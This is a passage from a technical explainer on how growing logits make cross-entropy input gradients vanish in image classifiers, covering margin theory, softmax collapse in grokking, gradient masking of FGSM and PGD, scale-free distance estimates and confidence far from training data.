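The distance k has more effect than the length of training. For the closest training points, the margin would reach 103, where the gradient is too small even for a subnormal number, only after about 5 × 10⁴⁴ steps. An input seven times as far away reaches that margin after about 2.5 million steps. In a linear classifier, then, an attack that starts far from the boundary loses its usable gradient much earlier in training than one that starts close to it.

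### Deep networks

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier, but its inputs change as the earlier layers train, so the linear theorem doesn't apply directly. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extends the theorem to homogeneous networks, a large family that includes many deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its logits by cᴸ. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) have this property.

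Their theorem assumes that the training loss has fallen low enough to guarantee that every training point is classified correctly. For ReLU networks, it covers only gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. For ordinary steps, it requires a smoother network than standard ReLU units allow. Under these conditions, the loss goes to zero and the length of the weight vector grows like (log t)^(1/L).

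The weights of a deep network therefore grow more slowly than those of a linear classifier, but its logits grow just as fast. Raising (log t)^(1/L) to the power L gives log t, so the smallest training margin grows at the same rate whatever the depth. In a ten-layer network, making every weight 7% larger roughly doubles the logits.

Lyu and Li also show that the smallest margin divided by |θ|ᴸ, called the normalised margin, tends to increase during training. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the standard first-order conditions for maximising it. These conditions guarantee the largest possible normalised margin in a linear classifier, but not in a deep network.

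Many practical networks are not homogeneous because they have bias terms or connections that skip layers. Prieto and colleagues point out that the last layer is usually still homogeneous, and that scaling it alone scales all the logits. They saw the same alignment of updates with the scaling direction in networks with and without bias terms. The CIFAR-10 network of Soudry and colleagues also behaved roughly as the linear theorem predicts. The length of its last-layer weights rose from 13.6 at epoch 50 to 20.3 at epoch 400 and 27.5 at epoch 4,000, so each 8- to 10-fold increase in training time added about 7. The network's final training loss of 0.00003 implies an average training margin of at least 10.

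Much larger margins are possible with special training. Lyu and Li trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with a learning rate that they increased as the loss fell:

| Epochs | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 99.1% |

MNIST has 60,000 training images, so an average loss of 10⁻¹²⁰ means every one had a margin above 260. At epoch 935, a standard 32-bit loss would have given an input gradient of exactly zero for every training image, even though test accuracy had barely changed since epoch 38.

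Standard code could not have trained the network this far, because the weight gradients would have vanished too. Lyu and Li converted the logits to 64 bits, divided the loss by its value in the previous epoch, and adjusted the learning rate to compensate. With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin of the same kind of network still grew, but slowly.

### Why test loss rises at the same time

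Even the maximum-margin boundary usually puts some test points on the wrong side. Such a point has a negative k and a loss of about |k| log t. With k = −0.5, the loss is 3.5 after a thousand steps and 6.9 after a million. The losses of correctly classified points go to zero, so the misclassified ones eventually determine the average loss. Soudry and colleagues prove that the validation loss grows at least as fast as log t if even one validation point is on the wrong side of the maximum-margin boundary.

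If the correctly classified images had contributed nothing to the validation loss of Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the average loss per misclassified image would have been 4.2 at epoch 50 and about 13 at epoch 4,000. The network made fewer mistakes with longer training, but it made them with much more confidence. Soudry and colleagues therefore recommend using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

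### Average gradients on training and test images

The input gradient of a misclassified point also grows, approaching the length of the margin gradient, |ŵ| log t. This helps explain an early observation that seems to contradict the vanishing gradient.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 images at their original size and enlarged to as much as 256 × 256 pixels. They tracked the average length of the input gradient during training. After about 50 epochs, it fell steadily on training images but rose on test images, more steeply for larger images. Test loss rose over the same period while test error fell. They suggested that away from the training points, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training.

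That may be part of the explanation, but an average can also rise while most of the gradients behind it vanish. Take 100 test points in the linear example, 99 of them with k = 3 and one misclassified with k = −0.5:

| Steps | Gradient at each of the 99 points | Gradient at the misclassified point | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 13.8 | 0.14 |

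The average doubles, even though the gradient at 99% of the points becomes useless for an attack. Points very close to the boundary have a similar effect, since the factor 1/(1 + eᵐ) is 1/2 where the margin is zero. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report averages, so their curves do not show how many test gradients had vanished. Someone planning an attack would learn more from the share of gradients below some cut-off, such as the 59% that the work on Bayesian neural networks counted for CIFAR-10. The average over training images shows the decay more directly than the average over test images, because few or no training images are still misclassified late in training.

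Logit growth also makes the margin gradient longer, which counteracts the decay. In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) found that the variance of the logits and the lengths of the weight vector and logit gradients all grew as a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They took these gradients with respect to the weights, not the input, so the results are only indirect evidence about the margin gradient.

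Fort and Ganguli also built a random model in which the logits and their gradients grow together. In this model, the largest curvature of the loss first rises, because the logit gradients get longer, and then falls, because the probabilities approach 0 and 1. The input gradient of a correctly classified image likewise rises and then falls as its logits are scaled up.

### Softmax collapse

Rounding errors can stop an attack, and Prieto and colleagues showed that they can also stop training. They studied grokking, in which a network first fits its training data without doing better on test data, then suddenly generalises much later. Grokking often doesn't happen without weight decay, a common technique that shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

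The main task was addition modulo 113. The input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and the correct class is the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. There are 12,769 such pairs, and in the main experiment the network trained on 40% of them and was tested on the rest. The network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units and trained without weight decay.

At every epoch, Prieto and colleagues counted the training examples for which the computed sum of exponentials was exactly equal to the labelled class's exponential. They call this state softmax collapse. It is the absorption error that removes the labelled class's term from the gradient. The results depended on the size of the training set and on the precision of the softmax:

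- With 40% of the pairs, collapse began before test accuracy had improved at all, and the network never generalised. Computing the softmax in 64 bits did not rescue it.
- With larger training sets, test accuracy began to rise and then stopped when collapse set in. This happened later in 64 bits than in 32, so the 64-bit network reached a higher test accuracy.
- In 16 bits, collapse came earlier still and test accuracy was lower.

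Setting the labelled class's gradient to zero by hand stopped generalisation in much the same way. This is good evidence that losing this term causes the failure, even though the wrong classes' terms remain.

Prieto and colleagues then tested two interventions. The first, StableMax, replaces the exponential in the softmax with a function that changes much more slowly:

s(z) = z + 1 if z ≥ 0, and s(z) = 1/(1 − z) if z < 0

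For two logits of 50 and −50, the ordinary softmax gives the wrong class a probability of 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, while StableMax gives it about 0.0004. With StableMax, the networks generalised without weight decay at the 40% setting, where they had previously failed, although their weights still grew substantially. StableMax is equivalent to an ordinary softmax applied to the logarithms of the rescaled logits, so the logits can become far larger before absorption begins.

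The other intervention, ⊥Grad, tackles the growth itself. It removes the part of the weight gradient g that points along the current weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θᵀg / θᵀθ) θ

With ⊥Grad, training can't lower the loss just by scaling up all the weights. The networks generalised without the long delay. On subtraction modulo 113, a small transformer reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps.

These experiments all concern weight gradients, but the results partly apply to input gradients too, because both are computed from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. Backpropagation multiplies these by the derivatives of the logits with respect to either the weights or the input. If p_y − 1, the loss derivative for the labelled class's logit, rounds to zero, both gradients lose that class's term.

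The weight gradient is an average over many examples, so a few low-confidence ones can keep training going after the gradients from the others have collapsed. An attack, however, uses only the input gradient at a single image. Input gradients can therefore vanish at many images while training still appears to work normally.

### Logit scale, weight norm and the choice of loss

In most of these experiments, the weights and the logits grew together. Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the two in small networks that learned addition modulo 59 or 97. From early in training, Truong rescaled the weights after each step to hold their norm (overall length) at a chosen value, and divided the logits by a fixed number, the temperature, before computing the loss. Changing the temperature alters the logit scale but not the weight norm.

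For modulus 59, raising the weight norm by 15% delayed generalisation from step 3,675 to step 12,600. Keeping the higher norm but dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.7 brought it back to step 3,450. The temperature that restored the original logit scale removed 83% of the extra delay, and 89% for modulus 97. The network took about as long to fit the training data as before, so it is unlikely that the temperature simply sped up training in general. Most of the effect of large weights therefore came from large logits. This is a reason to track the logits or margins, rather than the weight norm, to tell whether a network's gradients are about to vanish.

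Truong also found a case where rounding errors had the opposite effect from what Prieto and colleagues describe. When the norm was raised by 25%, a network trained in 32 bits generalised after about 25,000 steps, even though 31% of the training examples had collapsed. The same network in 64 bits had not generalised after 60,000 steps. Truong treats the 32-bit result as spurious and leaves it out of the main analysis. Truong's networks used weight decay and a fixed norm, so the two findings can both be right, but collapse evidently doesn't always prevent generalisation.

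Logit growth also depends on the loss function. Squared error, for example, compares a network's outputs with a target of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Outputs that overshoot their targets raise this loss, so training does not push the outputs to grow without limit. When Truong repeated the temperature test with squared error, the logit scale hardly changed.

Cacioli (2026), in *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, compared cross-entropy and squared error on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained with predictive coding, in which the units repeatedly adjust their activity to reduce prediction errors before the weights change. Over ten runs with each loss, the average length of the logit vector was 11.5 with cross-entropy and 0.78 with squared error, while accuracy was almost the same, at 78.5% and 79.0%. These runs lasted only 25 epochs, and the average margin under cross-entropy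 was 2.7, far too small for the gradient to vanish. The gap in logit scale therefore appears well before saturation becomes a problem. These runs don't show how far it would widen with longer training.

### Limiting logit growth during training

Weight decay, label smoothing and early stopping all limit the growth of the logits. But they change the boundary the network learns, so a network retrained with one of them can't be used to measure the boundary of an existing network. Dividing the existing network's logits by a positive constant leaves its boundary unchanged.

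Weight decay is closely related to adding a penalty (λ/2)|w|² to the loss, and is equivalent to it under plain gradient descent. The penalty shrinks the weights along the same direction in which scaling enlarges them. Prieto and colleagues observed that the network lowers its cross-entropy while its weights grow, until further scaling no longer reduces the sum of cross-entropy and penalty.

A linear classifier with a single training point shows where this balance lies. With |ŵ| = 1, the margin m of that point settles where

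1/(1 + eᵐ) = λm

For λ = 0.0001, this gives a margin of 7.2. An input three times as far from the boundary then has a margin of about 22, which exceeds the 16.6 at which 32-bit code loses the labelled class's term. An input seven times as far away has a margin of about 51. Raising λ to 0.01 lowers the training margin to 3.4, but the input seven times as far away still has a margin of more than 23. Weight decay stops the growth but doesn't guarantee a usable gradient everywhere. It also moves the boundary, because training with a fixed penalty generally doesn't lead to the maximum-margin solution, as Soudry and colleagues note.

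**Label smoothing** replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and shares the difference equally among all the classes. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the labelled class has a target of 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss at a training point is then lowest at a margin of log 91, or about 4.5, and rises beyond that. At that margin 1 − p_y is 0.09, so the ordinary cross-entropy loss does not saturate and an attack can use it. An attack that reuses the smoothed training loss gets a zero gradient at the optimum, because the derivative of that loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the target, and the two are equal there.

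Label smoothing favours the same margin for training points near the boundary and far from it, rather than the largest possible margin for the nearest points. In support of this, Truong, Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) showed that penalising the logits directly pushes linear classifiers towards clustered logits and can also bring about grokking. Neither method limits the margin at inputs outside the training set.

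Early stopping ends training before the logits have grown very large, usually at the epoch of lowest validation loss. This often lowers accuracy, as in the run by Soudry and colleagues, where the error was lower at the end of training than when validation loss was lowest. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared networks at the epochs of lowest test loss with the same networks at the end of training. The later versions were sometimes more accurate but much more vulnerable to PGD. Saturation can't explain the greater vulnerability, because saturation makes attacks fail. Longer training doesn't always make networks more vulnerable, though. Lyu and Li found that it made their MNIST network harder to attack.

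## Why the loss gradient stops measuring distance to the boundary

Multiplying all the logits by a positive number leaves the decision boundary where it was, but a large enough multiplier brings the input gradient at a correctly classified point as close to zero as one likes. The size of the gradient therefore cannot measure how far away the boundary is. In the two-pixel network, the image (0.7, 0.7) is 0.2 from the boundary in l∞ at every scale:

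| Logits multiplied by | Logit margin | Length of input gradient | l∞ distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 14 | 0.000042 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 140 | 8 × 10⁻⁵⁹ (zero in 32 bits) | 0.2 |

Even within a single network, the length of the loss gradient doesn't reliably rank images by their distance to the boundary. Suppose image A has a margin of 5 and a margin gradient of length 50, while image B has a margin of 4 and a margin gradient of length 10. If the margin is linear, A is 0.1 from the boundary in l2 and B is 0.4 away. The input gradients of the loss have lengths 0.33 for A and 0.18 for B, so the closer image has the longer gradient. Multiplying the logits by five changes these lengths to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. B's gradient is now about 30 times as long as A's, although neither distance has changed.

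Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, made the scale argument and tested it on a CIFAR-10 network that other researchers had trained with a new loss as a defence. PGD on the cross-entropy loss with ε = 8/255 gave a robust accuracy of 90.2%, which fell to 12.9% when they divided the logits by a million. A larger step size then lowered it to 2.5%. The larger step had made no difference before the division, as expected if the gradient was zero. Their own attack, FAB, which does not depend on the logit scale, gave 0.3% on the original network.

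Defensive distillation provides similar evidence. It trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T and then removes the division, so the logits end up roughly T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the average sum of absolute logits rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 with T = 100. But when they measured distances with their own attack on MNIST, the average distance to an adversarial example had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They also found that dividing the logits by T repaired an older optimisation attack but not FGSM, a difference that remains unexplained.

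### A distance estimate in which the scale cancels

The logit margin and its gradient both grow in proportion to the logit scale, so their ratio doesn't depend on it. This ratio gives a first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary:

d ≈ |m(x)| / ‖∇ₓm(x)‖

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures distance. For l2 distance, it is also the l2 norm. For l∞ distance, it is the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, because changing every pixel by at most ε can lower a linear margin by at most ε times that sum. The smallest ε that can bring the margin to zero is therefore the original margin divided by the sum.

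At (0.7, 0.7), the estimate is 1.4/7 = 0.2 in l∞ and 1.4/5 = 0.28 in l2. Both are exact because the network is linear. Multiplying the logits by 100 leaves the l∞ estimate at 140/700 = 0.2. For more than two classes, Croce and Hein compute the ratio for each wrong class and take the smallest. The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the closest boundary, because the margin to a class with a lower logit may be much steeper.

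The estimate has to use logits. With two classes, applying the same formula to the difference between the softmax probabilities gives sinh(m)/‖∇ₓm‖ instead of m/‖∇ₓm‖. In the two-pixel network, this is 0.27 instead of 0.2. Multiplying the logits by ten raises it to about 8,600, even though the image's pixels range only from 0 to 1.

When the function is curved, the first-order estimate can be far from the true distance. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) reports an example from a 12-layer network with smooth activation functions, trained to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10 using 200 wavelet coefficients per image instead of pixels. The researchers used numerical optimisation to find the closest boundary point to each image. For distances below 0.01, the first-order estimate was about half the true distance. For larger distances,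 it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more.

The direction of the gradient was more useful. When Yousefzadeh and O'Leary searched along it until the class changed, the distance was on average 1.06 times the distance to the closest boundary point found by an optimiser, which can miss the true minimum. For 7% of the images, the search left the range of valid images before it crossed a boundary. The angle between the gradient and the direction of the closest boundary point also tended to grow with the distance to that point.

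A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions, and the logits are linear within each one. The estimate is exact if the image's region extends at least as far as the estimated distance in every direction. Otherwise the slope can change on the way to the boundary, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance. Suppose the margin is 6 at an image and falls along a line at a rate of 10 per unit for the first 0.2, then at 40 per unit. It reaches zero after 0.3, but the estimate is 0.6. If the margin instead falls at 40 per unit for the first 0.1 and then at 10, it also reaches zero after 0.3, but the estimate is 0.15. In a region where the logits are constant, the estimate is infinite.

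### FGSM and PGD with a tiny or zero gradient

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so the gradient's size doesn't matter as long as the signs are right. With the two-pixel logits multiplied by ten, FGSM with ε = 0.25 still moves (0.7, 0.7) to (0.45, 0.45) and changes the prediction. FGSM fails when rounding changes the signs or turns entries into zeros. If every entry is zero, it returns the image unchanged. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) points out that the measured robust accuracy then equals the accuracy on clean images.

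Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, counted how often the input gradient was zero in a small sigmoid network trained with a penalty that pushed its hidden units into the flat parts of their range. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM did nothing. For the remaining images, the non-zero entries were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, but FGSM still succeeded on 62% of them, compared with about 97% of images in the ordinary network. The tiny gradients evidently kept only part of the right direction. These zeros came from the hidden layers rather than the softmax, but both kinds affect FGSM in the same way.

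PGD also uses the gradient's signs, and it can recover from a tiny gradient as long as the direction is right. Each step lowers the margin, which makes the next gradient larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of one of their softmax-based attack objectives grew from 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of about half a million. If the first gradient is zero, however, PGD stays at the same point and gets zero again. More steps, larger steps and momentum (adding part of the previous step to the next one) don't move it.

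Attackers often start PGD at a random point within ε of the image, which can help if the gradient is non-zero there. The random start itself seldom lowers the margin much in an image with thousands of pixels, because random changes to different pixels mostly cancel out. If the margin is linear and its gradient has n entries of equal size, a random start typically changes the margin by 1/√(3n) as much as the best change of the same maximum size. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, this ratio is 1/96.

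If an image has a margin of 140 and is 0.2 from the boundary, a well-aimed change within an attack's limit of ε = 0.25 could lower the margin by 175. A random start typically changes the margin by about 1.8, or 1/96 as much, though this fraction is somewhat larger when the gradient's entries are unequal. The margin would have to fall by 53 before the 32-bit gradient stopped rounding to zero, and restarting many times helps little when the required fall is many times the typical change. In the two-pixel network with the same margin and distance, about a quarter of random starts would lower the margin that far, so small examples make random starts look more useful than they are.

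A random start can also hide the failure, because PGD then returns the image with random noise added. This output passes a check that only tests whether it differs from the input.

Attacks that use l2 distance often divide the gradient by its length and take a step of fixed size. Like taking signs, this lets a tiny gradient work as well as a large one if its direction is accurate. If the gradient is zero, the division is zero by zero and returns "not a number". Some code avoids this by adding a small constant, such as 10⁻¹², to the length. A zero gradient then produces no movement, and a gradient much shorter than the constant produces almost none, even if its direction is accurate. With a margin gradient of length 1, the input gradient falls below 10⁻¹² at a margin of about 28.

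*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes an automatic check for such cases. The check marks an input as a failure if the gradient is zero or if computing it returns an error. This catches underflow, but a gradient that has lost only the labelled class's term is non-zero and passes.

### How close to the boundary the gradient is usable

The rounding limits are margins, but the distance estimate converts them into distances. Suppose the margin is roughly linear near the boundary, and let g be the l1 norm of the margin gradient there. A point at an l∞ distance d from the boundary then has a margin of

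m = g · d

In 32-bit arithmetic, the input gradient can lose its direction above a margin of about 16, and it can become exactly zero above about 87. Dividing both limits by g gives:

- a reliable direction for d < 16/g
- a non-zero gradient for d < 87/g

The gradient is therefore usable only within 16/g of the boundary on either side, if the loss at each point uses the class the network predicts there. If the loss uses a fixed label, the gradient vanishes only on that label's side, because the network is wrong on the other side. For l2 distance, the length of the margin gradient replaces g.

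Suppose g = 1,000 and pixels range from 0 to 1. The direction is reliable within 0.016 of the boundary, which is about 4 of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. The gradient is non-zero within 0.087, or about 22 steps. Doubling the logits doubles g and halves both widths, while the boundary stays where it was. The last two columns of the table follow an image 8/255 from the boundary:

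| g | Reliable direction within | Non-zero gradient within | Margin at 8/255 | Gradient at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.087 | 31 | Non-zero, possibly misdirected |
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.044 | 63 | Non-zero, possibly misdirected |
| 4,000 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 125 | Zero |

An attack with a slightly larger ε could cross the boundary in all three cases, but with g = 4,000, PGD started from the original image would never move.

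A g of about 1,000 is plausible for small colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner's l∞ attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network needed an average change of 0.0092 to reach the easiest wrong class. If the margin fell linearly, an image at that distance with a margin of 10 would have a g of about 1,100. Multiplying the network's logits by 100, roughly what distillation does at T = 100, would shrink the reliable band to less than a twentieth of one brightness step.

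For an image with a margin m above 16, the gradient's direction is reliable only over the last 16/m of the distance to the boundary. This is about half the distance for a margin of 31 and 11% for a margin of 140.

Yu and Xu plotted the gap between the two largest logits for three CIFAR-10 networks that others had trained to resist attacks. The gaps stayed below 1 in the first network and below about 10 in the second, but reached the thousands in the third, up to about 25,000. For a correctly classified image with a gap of 10,000, the gradient's direction is reliable only over the last 0.16% of the distance to the boundary. The third network uses the same defence as the network on which Croce and Hein had fixed PGD by dividing the logits. Dividing by 1,000 would reduce gaps of 5,000–25,000 to 5–25, mostly inside the reliable range.

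Yu and Xu also ran an experiment that supports the limits. Using the network with gaps below about 10, they rescaled the logits at every PGD step to hold the gap at a chosen value, then raised that value. The attack failed at different values in 16, 32 and 64 bits but otherwise behaved much the same in all three. Without rescaling, PGD gave nearly the same robust accuracy in every format, so rounding is unlikely to be the main reason their rescaled loss gives lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on this network.

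The derivation depends on the margin being roughly linear. Carlini and Wagner give some support for this by following the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. For 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit's correlation with a straight line was above 0.9. That still allows considerable curvature, and the lines were short because the adversarial examples were close to the images. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's results suggest that a value of g measured far from the boundary can be much too large, which would make the calculated band too narrow. Measuring g at a boundary point is therefore better.

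### Movement of the boundary during training

Training changes the logit scale and the boundary at the same time, so a shrinking input gradient doesn't show which way the boundary has moved. In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the distance to the boundary while training small networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. After each epoch, they ran the attack DeepFool on 1,000 images at a time from the training and test sets. DeepFool treats the network as linear, steps to the estimated boundary, and repeats until the predicted class changes.

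Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary was very close to the images before training. The average distance jumped after the first epoch, then fell and never returned to its peak. On Fashion-MNIST it was still falling late in the 40 epochs they plotted, when error rates were changing little. On MNIST it fell only a little. Training and test images were at similar distances from the boundary throughout. When the researchers replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples, the distance fell much less on Fashion-MNIST and rose slightly on MNIST.

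Those experiments did not track confidence, but others show that margins usually grow during training. If an image's margin m grows while its distance d shrinks, then g, which is roughly m/d, must grow faster than m. The usable band narrows as the boundary approaches the image. Someone who judged distance by the input gradient of the loss would see that gradient shrink and might conclude that the boundary had moved away.

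DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance, so part of the fall could come from the bound becoming tighter. Saturation is unlikely to have caused the fall. Mickisch and colleagues say their DeepFool linearises the softmax probabilities, and if their code did so, growing confidence would have made its steps too long and increased the measured distances. When DeepFool failed, they added random noise to the image and tried again, which would tend to increase them too. Their abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but the paper leaves those results for a later version.

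Mickisch and colleagues had no firm explanation for why the boundary moved closer to correctly classified images during training. They doubted that overfitting was the cause, because test error was falling at the same time. Limited network capacity also seemed unlikely, since adversarial training kept the boundary farther away in the same architectures. They suggested that the loss pushes the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes such an image, the image becomes correctly classified but is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. But the other correctly classified images seemed to be getting closer to the boundary too. *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples* (Nar, Ocal and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed cross-entropy and gradient-based training as the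 cause of small distances.

The theory of linear classifiers predicts that, as training continues, the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary approaches its maximum. The average distance can fall while this happens, so its fall doesn't contradict the theory.

Later evidence is mixed. *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. On the Cora and CiteSeer datasets, accuracy under attack peaked and then fell with further training, a drop that saturation can't explain.

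In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report that in several kinds of network, accuracy under PGD began to rise long after test accuracy had settled. They call this delayed robustness. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, accuracy under attack began to rise after about 10,000 steps and almost equalled test accuracy by 200,000. But PGD would give the same curve if the gradient rounded to zero on more and more images, so this result alone doesn't show that the boundary moved away from them.

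Humayun and colleagues also counted, without using the loss gradient, how many hidden units switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of each image. Late in training this number fell, and the edges between linear regions gathered near the decision boundary. The first-order estimate would then hold over a longer distance around each image but break down close to the boundary. The count shows that the network became simpler around the images, but it doesn't measure the distance to the boundary.

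Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, also found delayed robustness with AutoAttack, a group of attacks, some of which don't use the cross-entropy gradient. Saturation is therefore a much weaker explanation for their result. They link the effect to a few hidden activations that grow far larger than the rest. In a small vision transformer, setting the four largest to zero cut the share of predictions that survived the attack from 40% to 22%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 39%. Zeroing the four largest also reduced accuracy on clean images from 72% to 59%.

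These findings may be compatible with those of Mickisch and colleagues. Fahradyan and colleagues used small attacks, with an ε of 0.03 on MNIST, so their accuracy under attack depends only on how many images lie very close to the boundary, which can fall even as the average distance falls. The training times also differ. In Humayun and colleagues' MNIST run, with 1,000 images in batches of 200, the rise began after about 2,000 epochs, while Mickisch and colleagues plotted only 40. The boundary could approach the images early in training and retreat much later. Testing this would require measuring distances over thousands of epochs with an attack that doesn't depend on the logit scale.

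## Measuring boundary volume at points away from the training data

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the size of a decision boundary by sampling random points and using FGSM to check whether each one is close to the boundary. Some of these points look like noise and lie far from any training image. If the network is extremely confident at such a point, FGSM gets a tiny or zero gradient and may miss a nearby boundary.

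Random points also have no true label, so an attack that searches for a change of prediction must use the predicted class as the label. The attack therefore always starts on the side of the boundary where the gradient can vanish, unlike an attack on a misclassified test image.

### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network becomes arbitrarily confident along almost every ray from the origin. The linear regions of such a network are convex and finite in number, and within each one the logits are

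z(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a list of constants. The theorem assumes that V has no two identical rows in any region. For almost every input x, there is then a class k with

pₖ(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

A ray can't return to a convex region after leaving it, and the number of regions is finite, so the ray stays in a single region beyond some α. There, each logit is a linear function of α with slope vₖ · x, where vₖ is the row of V for class k. Unless two classes tie for the largest slope, the margin of the class with the largest slope grows roughly in proportion to α.

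Hein and colleagues call the condition on the rows very weak. It fails, for example, where the logits are constant, because every row of V is zero there. The theorem doesn't cover rays that end in such a region.

By the same argument, the input gradient shrinks like e^(−sα), because in the last region the margin is sα + b for some positive s and its gradient is constant. In the two-pixel network, the margin along the ray through (0.7, 0.7) is 4.9α − 3.5, which passes 87 at an α of about 18.5, near the point (13, 13).

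The point (13, 13), however, is not an image, because pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Within the square of possible images, the two-pixel network's margin never exceeds 3.5. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to a bounded set of images. Whether a network saturates inside the cube of possible images depends on its logit scale.

Dividing the logits by a constant makes s smaller but still positive, so no single divisor keeps the gradient usable at every distance. The margin has a maximum inside the cube, so a large enough divisor can keep the gradient usable throughout it.

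The theorem does not apply to some architectures. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each input, keeps the logits bounded. Batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the training data, does not guarantee this. But a bound on the logits helps an attack only if it is small enough. If the bound allows a margin of 150, the 32-bit gradient can still be zero.

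Even a network with low confidence far from the training data may have no useful gradient there. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on the training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from those points. The logits are almost flat there, so the margin gradient vanishes.

Rashid and colleagues propose an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit uses the squares of the last hidden layer's outputs, so it eventually outgrows the other logits. Far along a ray in a ReLU network, this class's margin over the others grows with the square of the distance. An attack that uses the predicted class as its label would lose its gradient faster than it would without the extra class.

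### Noise inside the image cube

Hein and colleagues also measured the networks' confidence on noise images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Half were training images with their pixels shuffled, and half were uniformly random. The researchers blurred both kinds and stretched the contrast to the full range, then used PGD to look for the most confident prediction within an l∞ distance of 0.3 of each noise image. The networks had trained for 100 epochs with weight decay.

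A separate test looked for the smallest factor, at least 1, by which each uniformly random image had to be multiplied to reach 99.9% confidence.

| Training data | Mean confidence on test images | On noise | On adversarial noise | Median factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 8.1 |
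| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 | 9.9 |

Scaling always worked, as the theorem predicts, but most of the scaled inputs lay outside the cube. When the researchers clipped them back into it, at least 98.7% still had a confidence above 95%. However, the clipped images are unlike typical random points because, with a scaling factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to 1.

These confidences are high for noise, but most are too low to make a gradient vanish. All four median factors are above 1, so more than half of the original random images had a confidence below 99.9%. That means a margin below 9.1 in a ten-class network and below 11.5 in a hundred-class network, and a 32-bit gradient is still accurate at margins that small.

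The average confidences also limit how many of the blurred noise images could be saturated. A ten-class network's confidence is at least 0.1, so an average of 0.463 means that at most 40% of the MNIST noise images had a confidence near 1. For CIFAR-10 the limit is 81%. Networks with larger logits could have much larger margins at the same points, but these results don't show that gradients vanish at most random points in the cube.

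Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise, including at the nearby points where PGD found the highest confidence. This raised the median scaling factor on CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. Even with this training, scaling an input far enough always led to high confidence.

### The volume of a tube around the boundary

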